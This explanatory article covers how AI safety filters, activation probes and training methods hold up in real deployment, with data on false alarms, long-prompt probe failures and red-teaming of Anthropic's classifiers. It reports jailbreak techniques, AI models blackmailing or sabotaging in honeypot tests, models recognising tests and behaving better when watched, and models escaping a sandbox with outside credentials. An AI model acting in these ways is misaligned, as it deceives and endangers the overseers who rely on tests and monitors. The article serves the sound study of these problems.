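# Funding and validating AI safety methods at deployment scale

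## From experiment to deployed system

An artificial intelligence (AI) safety method is a technique meant to make an AI system behave safely, applied either during training or while the system runs. Most of these systems are large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text that can answer questions, write software or carry out tasks on a computer. Many safety methods work well in experiments but fall short in a product with millions of users, because they cost too much to run, block too many harmless requests or miss attacks that nobody tried in the laboratory. Companies, governments and researchers disagree about how to detect these problems before people rely on a method, and about who should pay for the testing.

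### Training methods and runtime safeguards

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. The model is the program that learned from data, and the system is the model plus everything around it, such as a user interface or a content filter. Safety methods divide in roughly the same way, into those applied to the model and those applied to what surrounds it.

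A training method changes the model. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare alternative answers, the developer turns their preferences into a score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The method requires no extra computation when customers later use the model. According to Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice at frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), users can bypass such training by rephrasing a request or splitting it into steps, and retraining the model on a few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo it.

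A runtime safeguard leaves the model alone and checks its inputs, outputs or internal states while people use it. One example is the activation probe. On the way to an answer, a language model turns each token of text (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads those numbers. The simplest kind that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* computes

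$$f(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_{j}$$

where $x_j$ holds the activations for the $j$-th of the $n$ tokens in a prompt $S$, and $w$ is a list of weights that the probe learned from labelled examples. A further function turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the safeguard steps in when that number exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Since the model has computed the activations anyway, the probe adds almost nothing to the cost.

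### Testing a model and validating a method

A test of a model checks whether the AI is dangerous, for example whether it could help a novice make a chemical weapon or whether it deceives the people it works for. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists three ways to check for misbehaviour like deception: fixed sets of test cases, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which the auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour.

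Validating a safety method is different from assessing a model's capabilities. It means gathering evidence that a method, such as a particular filter, works under the conditions in which people will rely on it, and establishing what it costs. Many frontier developers separate the two assessments in their procedures. As the Frontier Model Forum describes it, a company first assesses what a model can do and, if the model crosses a danger threshold, applies safeguards and assesses those. The results of one assessment provide little evidence about the other, so a company can understand a model thoroughly and still have a useless filter.

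A safeguard can err by flagging a harmless case, which is a false positive, or by missing a harmful one, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases it misses. Raising the threshold $\tau$ lowers the false positive rate and raises the false negative rate, so adjusting $\tau$ lets a developer trade one kind of error for the other but not eliminate both.

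Error rates alone can mislead, because the share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common harmful exchanges are. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On a laboratory test set with 1,000 of each, it catches 900 harmful exchanges and raises one false alarm. In a product that handles ten million exchanges a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, the same filter still catches 900 but also flags about 10,000 harmless exchanges, so about eleven out of every twelve flags are wrong.

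### What changes at deployment scale

Deployment scale means five conditions that a method meets in a real product: traffic, variety of users, length of use, cost limits and hostile users. The imaginary filter shows the effect of traffic. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more, so even very rare errors happen throughout the day.

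The people who use a deployed system are more varied than a set of test prompts. Some researchers have found chatbots more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data, which include many languages of the Global South. A model working on its own may also keep at a task for days. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited internal use of one such model exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

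Cost limits rule out some safeguards that would otherwise work. A developer pays for every check on every exchange, and the user waits while it runs. Having a second language model of similar ability read everything could double the cost, as Kramár and colleagues point out. Hostile users also look for gaps in the safeguards. One crowd-sourced effort that Bengio and colleagues cite collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Because attackers, unlike ordinary users, adapt to a filter, its measured miss rate may be wrong within a few months.

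Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build or test a method and the data it is applied to in use. At Google DeepMind, Kramár and colleagues found that probes they had trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, which are common in real use. The probes were meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble prompts from people defending their own systems. A commercial service also runs a model in changing batch sizes, and often at a different numerical precision from the one used to produce the probe's training data, which slightly alters the activations. However, *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), a study of 768 probes, found this harmless as long as the input stayed the same. Intuition is a poor guide to which differences matter, so people have to measure their effects.

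### The path from paper to product

Published cases of safety methods moving from paper to product follow similar steps, though no rulebook prescribes them. A research group tries an idea and scores it on prepared prompts. A developer then rebuilds the method for its own model, sets the thresholds, recruits people to attack it (red-teaming), and perhaps runs it on real traffic without acting on its decisions (shadow deployment) before letting it block anything.

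The best-documented example comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In 2025 it published Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained using a written set of rules about permitted and forbidden content. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse, mainly with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version held up well against attack, but Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that its use in products was limited because it needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of production traffic.

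Their team, also at Anthropic, first attacked the old system and found two new ways past it. In one, the attacker scatters fragments of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking text. In the other, the model answers in a code that makes no sense without the question. A classifier that reads question and answer together made both attacks harder, but increased the safeguard's compute use by about 50%. The team then cut that classifier's compute use by a factor of more than 40, through general engineering and by having lightweight checks, including a probe, screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive check. In shadow deployment the final system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 exchanges per million, down from 3,800 refusals per million. Most of these refusals and flags were presumably on harmless requests, since attacks are rare. Over 1,700 hours of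 red-teaming produced no single attack that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions.

The main obstacles between paper and product were price and false alarms, and removing them took a second research project. Anyone with a downloadable model can try out an idea, but after that the developer owns the model, the traffic and the computers, and decides what to build, what counts as good enough and what to publish. No outsider could repeat the 0.05% measurement, because only Anthropic has that traffic.

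The developer also controls the model's own parallel path to deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides this path into research in sealed-off test environments, internal deployment under close monitoring, and external deployment with protection against misuse and misalignment at scale. Some companies then widen access in steps, from a few partners to verified customers and eventually the public. Outside organisations take part when a developer lets them in. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes agreements of this kind with four evaluators.

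### Which methods are in use

Bengio and colleagues found that almost all of the most capable models undergo adversarial training, in which developers construct attacks on their own model and train it to withstand them. Filters on inputs and outputs are also widespread. Two other methods had seen little use in production by February 2026: interpretability, which studies a model's internal computations, and formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a model satisfies some safety condition. The proofs do not yet scale to large models, and they assume that test conditions match those of use, which may not hold at deployment scale.

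That verdict already needs a qualification for interpretability. Activation probes began as a tool for studying what models represent internally and are now working safeguards. The findings of Kramár and colleagues informed probes that now guard public versions of Google's Gemini model. At OpenAI, probes are the first layer of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents, according to its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* reports that OpenAI sets these probes to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms, and also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag for further review. OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs and the internal traffic of its coding tool Codex skip the probes and go straight to an AI reviewer. Used this way, probes are a filter that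 takes little compute, but they don't explain why a model acts as it does, which is what many interpretability researchers want to understand.

Scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems that may outperform their supervisors, has not visibly made the same move. One such method has two models argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case in which a frontier developer uses such a protocol in production. Undocumented use remains possible, and Bengio and colleagues remark that the public does not know how far developers use AI to help human evaluators when they train their most advanced systems. Unlearning, which tries to delete dangerous knowledge from a finished model, was still exploratory in mid-2025, when the Frontier Model Forum reported that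 developers relied more on measures applied after deployment because they could implement and assess those more reliably.

### How little research looks at deployed systems

The scientific literature contains little about how these methods perform in products. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, produced by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability with the help of a language model. Separately, they searched titles and abstracts for terms related to high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and factual errors. They counted papers by share of authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors got credit for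 half a paper.

On that count, 67 of all 1,527 corporate papers on generative AI (4%) and 217 of all 3,578 academic ones (6%) touched on the high-risk areas. Only four papers in the collection addressed moderation and filtering, the runtime safeguards that products depend on.

The percentages deserve some caution because a keyword search identifies a paper's topic but not its setting. It could count a study of medical chatbots that was done entirely in a laboratory and miss a study of live traffic that uses none of the search terms. The count also leaves out system cards, in which some companies describe their testing of new models, and it stops before the Anthropic and Google papers discussed above, both of which drew on real user traffic. It is harder to attribute the count of four to these limitations, even if that number would be somewhat higher today.

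Strauss and colleagues blame limited access and developers' incentives. Developers hold the records of what users ask, how models respond and what goes wrong. Publishing these records invites lawsuits and helps competitors, so outside researchers rely on press reports and a few released chat logs. The newer papers fit this explanation rather well, since developers' employees wrote them.

Validating a safety method at deployment scale thus requires resources that, for now, only developers have, and there are four main positions on how to respond. One is that developers should validate their own methods, because they have the traffic and the engineers and suffer directly when a safeguard fails. Another is that independent assessors should test developers' methods and report what they find. Advocates of public funding and government authority argue that only a state can pay for trials of this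 size and compel companies to take part. The most sceptical view is that staged validation, a series of increasingly realistic trials, is not enough no matter who runs it, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently once it is over.

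## Why filters and probes perform differently in real use

Runtime safeguards work less well in products than in the laboratory, mainly because harmful exchanges are rare, inputs differ from those used in development, and every check must use little compute. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published enough about their own safeguards to trace the effects of all three.

### The arithmetic of rare events

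Let $p$ be the share of exchanges that are harmful, $d$ the share of harmful exchanges that a filter detects, and $f$ its false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is then

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}$$

A filter's precision is the fraction of the exchanges it flags that are harmful. Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day, one in a million is harmful, and the filter flags 90% of the harmful exchanges and 0.05% of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag 90 harmful exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 557 would be correct.

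The 0.05% figure is realistic because Anthropic measured that flag rate for its 2026 system. The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption. A developer can't measure the true figure directly, because a filter doesn't flag the attacks it misses.

When harmful exchanges are this rare, the formula is roughly $pd/f$, so the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. Raising detection from 90% to 100% would add ten correct flags a day and barely improve the ratio. For half of all flags to be correct, the filter could raise at most one false alarm per 1.1 million harmless exchanges. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require testing more than three million harmless examples without a false alarm, and few laboratory test sets are nearly that large.

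The effect of a false positive depends on what the developer does with a flag. If the filter blocks automatically, one harmless exchange in 2,000 fails. Someone who sends ten messages a day would run into that about twice a year, which most customers would probably put up with. But *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the original study of Anthropic's filters, found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole, so a toxicologist might be blocked every day by a filter with a low average error rate.

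Human review is harder still, because at five minutes per flag, the imaginary service would need more than 500 full-time reviewers to find its 90 harmful exchanges. A second automatic check that keeps 90% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones would leave 81 correct flags and about 500 false ones, which six reviewers could read. That calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers trained on the same data may well wrongly flag the same harmless sentences, in which case the second adds little.

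The severity of the response matters too. A flag that is probably wrong can justify withholding one answer, but hardly closing an account. Developers can improve the odds that a flag is right by looking for users who set off the filter repeatedly, as Anthropic's announcement of its first classifiers (2025) suggested, although the toxicologist would also do so.

Thresholds reflect these trade-offs. For the Gemini probes, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold $\tau$ that minimised a weighted average of error rates. They weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, and 25 times as heavily as false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. Because these weights apply to rates and not to single cases, one missed attack still counts as much as 100,000 false alarms on ordinary traffic if one exchange in a million is an attack.

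### Why the Gemini probes failed on long prompts

The Gemini probes read activations from a single layer in the middle of the model. To keep training affordable, Kramár and colleagues used only short prompts, with attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, made up mostly of ordinary program code. The simplest probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, missed 13.69% of the short attacks and 99.13% of the long ones.

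The failure comes from averaging scores across all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose each of the 50 tokens in a harmful request scores +10 and every harmless token scores −1. If the request appears in a 100-token prompt, the average is +4.5, well above a threshold of zero. In a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

A more elaborate design, the attention probe, learns which tokens deserve weight. In its basic form it computes

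$$f(S)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j\,v^{\top}y_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{\exp(q^{\top}y_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n}\exp(q^{\top}y_k)}$$

where $y_j$ holds the activations for token $j$ after a small neural network has processed them, and $q$ and $v$ are lists of weights that the probe learns. The list $q$ determines how much each token counts, and $v$ determines its score. This did better on short attacks, missing 9.98%, but it still missed 87.88% of the long ones. The weights $\alpha_j$ always add up to one, so hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens with a tiny weight each can drown out a few suspicious ones.

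Replacing the average with a maximum removes the dilution. The probe then takes the highest-scoring token, $\max_j v^{\top}y_j$, however much harmless text surrounds it. (The version that the team called MultiMax does this for several sets of weights and adds up the results.) But a maximum has the opposite weakness. If each harmless token has a probability $r$ of scoring above the threshold by accident, a prompt of $n$ tokens sets off a false alarm with probability

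$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If $r$ is one in a million, the formula gives 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. Real tokens aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide, but the tests showed the same problem. One maximum-based probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82.14% of the harmless long prompts.

The team selected a design between the two for further experiments. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest result. Text outside the window can't dilute the signal, and one stray token is less likely to cause an alarm. The results below are for long prompts, except the last column, which combines error rates from all nine test sets into one weighted figure.

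| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, short training prompts | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, long training prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Maximum over tokens (20 sets of weights) | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
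| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, as the third row shows, but it cost 22 times as much because activations for million-token prompts don't fit in the chips' memory. The new design and a probe found by AlphaEvolve both came close to the same overall error without that expense. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the probe it found had an overall error of 2.53%.

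Ordinary attention probes performed very well on public datasets whose training and test prompts came from the same source, so a laboratory comparison could easily have picked the wrong probe. Selecting individual probes was similarly difficult. The team trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but another version often did much better on the final tests. The choice of design affected performance far more than the choice of starting point.

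The tests also included shifts other than length. Some test conversations turned malicious gradually over several messages, and the selected probe missed 26.25% of those. It also flagged 11.48% of harmless conversations about security. No design was best on every test set.

### Using a larger model only for uncertain cases

A probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that does the same job, but language models handle unfamiliar prompts better. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two in a cascade with two thresholds. Prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold pass, and those it scores above the upper threshold count as attacks. The language model classifies the rest.

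Using a probe and sending about 8% of prompts on to Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error rate than using either alone. A cascade can reportedly beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost. Passing on more cases eventually made the results worse, because a probe is usually right when its score is extreme, and a second opinion then introduces more mistakes than it corrects. The margins of error are wide and overlap for most settings, so the ranking of the combinations is uncertain.

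Cascades address cost and some kinds of distribution shift, but they protect much less against hostile users. Kramár and colleagues state that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and they cite work arguing that this may be impossible. The selected probe missed 42.46% of a set of automatically generated attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65%, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than Flash, missing 33.87%. The attacker was another language model with only one attempt at each request, and a patient human might well do better.

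### Constitutional Classifiers, from prototype to product

Anthropic's filters began with the opposite imbalance. Sharma and colleagues tuned their prototype for robustness, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. This made it unusable in a product, but it was still a good target for red-teaming. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions.

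Over two months the participants put in more than 3,000 hours (the best estimate was 4,720), and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Partial successes were common. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading rather than in the filter. One apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the filter had flagged an answer. Tests of a classifier alone can't find this kind of failure, because the error is in the system around it.

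The team then built a more practical version by writing a longer list of permitted content, adjusting the thresholds and using a smaller language model as the classifier. In automated tests, this version cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but its extra refusals (0.38 percentage points) and extra compute (23.7%) limited its use in products.

The refusal figure came from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic noted that the rise was not statistically significant. It also covered only rules about chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the broader rules that the red-teamers had faced, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. The red-teamers had attacked the prototype, so their 3,000 hours of work provide only indirect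 evidence about the version that was cheap enough to use.

A public challenge in February 2025 tested the approach again with eight questions about chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. By the end of the week, four participants had got through all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The 339 participants who answered at least one question had spent a total of about 3,700 hours. Conditions favoured the attackers, because an automatic grader gave them immediate feedback and Anthropic left the filters unchanged throughout. Even so, the result was very different from that of the first programme, which took a similar number of hours.

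Cunningham and colleagues arrived at the 2026 system through a series of redesigns. They first replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with an exchange classifier that reads both together. They then put a smaller language model in front of it to screen all traffic, which passed on about 10%. Because the small model ran on everything, it still accounted for about 77% of the total computation. Replacing it with a probe cut the system's computation by a further factor of about eight. In the team's example using Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a small separate language model needs about 8 billion.

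Training the probe posed a problem of its own. It has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but the labels in the training data apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same words, and ordinary training would push the score for that shared opening towards 50%. The team therefore averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, which gives $\bar z_t$ at position $t$, and weighted the training error at each position by

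$$w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Positions with high scores dominate, so training heavily penalizes even a single confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. Such an alarm is also serious in use, where one flag ends the answer. The averaging serves much the same purpose as Google DeepMind's ten-token window.

In the finished system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times a separate classifier's score. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's and classifier's scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The expected benefit of a second check depends on this lower correlation.

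Cunningham and colleagues compare four versions. They report compute relative to their reconstruction of the previous generation, and they define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that obtained sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the target questions.

| System | Relative compute | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
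| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to compute if it guarded traffic to Claude Opus 4.

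False alarms fell by less than the headline figure of 87%, which compares Anthropic's new rate of 0.05% with its 2025 rate of 0.38%. The 2025 rate counted conversations under different rules, in a sample so small that a filter with a 0.05% rate would have flagged only two or three. The new rate counts individual queries from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Compared with the team's rebuilt version of the previous generation, the final version cut refusals from 0.073% to 0.050%, or by about a third. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

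The table also contains a case of distribution shift. The team set the thresholds of the first two systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but in production one refused nearly twice as much as the other.

The 1,700 hours of red-teaming uncovered no universal jailbreak and one high-risk vulnerability, found after 30 hours of work. This is encouraging evidence of robustness, but the numbers are small. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have uncovered between three and four vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of uncovering one or none. The result also depends on who is attacking. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage version without a probe, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

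### Accepting more false alarms for a more capable model

The 0.05% figure depended on how Anthropic tuned its filters, and the company gave up much of that improvement when it had a more dangerous model to protect. Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, could find and exploit software flaws better than nearly any human expert, so Anthropic tuned its filters conservatively. According to the company's launch announcement, they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. A session can contain many exchanges, so that figure isn't directly comparable with 0.05%, but users noticed the filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered them.

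Many of these false alarms were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocks even though it knows they are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter then reaches only this margin, not the dangerous material beyond it. To limit the effect of false alarms on other users, the system passes blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them outright.

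After researchers at Amazon found a way past the filters, the US government imposed export controls on the model, three days after its launch. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic said the method gave access only to routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do, but it trained a new classifier to block it. The classifier blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during everyday coding and debugging.

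In biology, by contrast, Fable 5 launched with almost all questions blocked. In August Anthropic rewrote the rules that define forbidden content, described harmless uses in much more detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. The company checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research but gave no miss rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the drop came entirely from better separation of harmful and harmless requests or partly from letting more harmful ones through. The same doubt applies to Fable 5.2, released in November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with version 5.1 and says Anthropic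 maintains that the safeguards are as robust as before.

A filter that sees only text cannot judge some requests, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask the same thing. Anthropic partly addresses this by checking who is asking. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos, the same underlying model without Fable's strong safeguards in those fields. At the end of November the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the purpose is to let safety and security measures keep up with the pace of development.

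## Why trained behaviour may not carry over to real use

Training a model to behave well avoids a filter's running costs and false alarms, but it is hard to find out what the model has learned. Training adjusts a model until it does well on a set of examples, and very different rules can do equally well on the same examples. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, which gave the same result until someone moved the coin.

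A language model that declines every chance to blackmail someone during training may have learned not to coerce people, or it may have learned only how to act in scenarios like the ones it was trained on. Its training scores would look the same either way.

### Training on the test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of correcting a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models, which sometimes did things in fictional dilemmas that their developers would never have wanted. In one dilemma, a model that handles an organisation's email learns that an employee is about to wipe it, and also finds evidence of that employee's affair, which it could use for blackmail. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it tempts the model to misbehave. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three honeypots that involved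 blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

The team blames a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which the model had no tools. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on the text it first learned from, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. It misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which is some evidence for this explanation.

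Training Sonnet 4 on dilemmas similar to those in the test helped surprisingly little. The team generated tens of thousands of these dilemmas and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted temptation. Having the model explain its ethical reasoning in the transcripts helped much more. The team then made the training less like the test by having a user face the dilemma while the model only gave advice.

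| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Same, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two rows show equally good results on the honeypots, but the results differed on a broader automated assessment that covers many other simulated situations. The advice data produced the best overall result on that assessment, while training on dilemmas similar to the honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on audits that the team had kept separate from training. Training on the test is therefore risky, because it removes a warning sign while leaving most of the misbehaviour in place. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released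 model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on that data.

Switching to advice was not enough on its own. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team skipped that step, the misbehaviour rate on the honeypots was 19%, only slightly lower than with no extra training.

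In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents survived later reinforcement learning and also appeared on a lighter version of the automated assessment. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats produced a smaller improvement, even though the model never needed the tools.

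The separate audits are still simulations, so these experiments show that good behaviour can spread from one kind of test to another, but they provide less direct evidence about customers' real tasks. Most of the experiments used small and mid-sized models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their audits can't rule out catastrophic actions by Opus 4.5, even though it scored 0% on the honeypots.

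### Disagreement about how far good behaviour spreads

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which the team's first attempt failed in the same way and the successes took many rounds of revising the data. But Lindsey's account suggests that the successful method has not solved the problem for newer models.

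OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a related method: training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the final stages of training. The documents about bad behaviour made the model behave worse in settings that resembled them, but the effect tended to disappear once the model had learned to reason step by step. On more realistic tests with chats and agents, the kind of document made no substantial difference.

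Anthropic's documents described one character in detail, and Anthropic followed them with its own mix of further training, so OpenAI's result doesn't refute Anthropic's. But nobody has isolated which difference matters, so a developer that copies a published training method has to retest it on its own model after all later training stages.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. It is voiced if the model writes down its suspicion, and unvoiced if the suspicion can be detected only in the model's internal activations. If a model behaves better whenever it suspects a test, training will look more successful than it is.

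According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it realised it was being tested. In experiments that Hobbhahn (2025) described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing a model's awareness of being in a test increased covert harmful behaviour, and strengthening that awareness reduced it.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, found that in 96% of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure comes from *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It doesn't measure how often the model concluded that it was in a test or acted differently as a result. To know whether the model can tell tests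 from real work, we would also need to know how often it considers this possibility in ordinary use, since a model that always suspects a test can't tell the two apart.

In UK AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%). Reading what a model writes is therefore a poor way to measure awareness, and it may get worse as models do more thinking without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the previous best was about six minutes. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill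 and colleagues (2026) conclude that some properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening faster than they expected.

Anthropic also looks in a model's activations for awareness of being tested. By that measure, such awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The complaint is fair, because how far to discount the results depends on that effect.

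In the worst case, a model's ability to recognise tests could make their results much weaker evidence of safety. Suppose a model passes 1,000 independent tests without misbehaving. If it never recognises a test, the result implies with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.3% of such situations. If it recognises 96% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 40 tests show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The upper limit is then about 7%, more than 20 times as high. The effect for Mythos 5.2 is probably much smaller, because a model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour.

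Because trained behaviour may not carry over to real use, it is hard to tell whether a model has really improved. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, with tasks that they could mostly solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 and its sibling Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, as Help Net Security reports. The improvement could come from better training or from better recognition of tests. UK AISI and Anthropic had already disagreed about those two explanations for the improved behaviour of models newer than Mythos 5, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used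 Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

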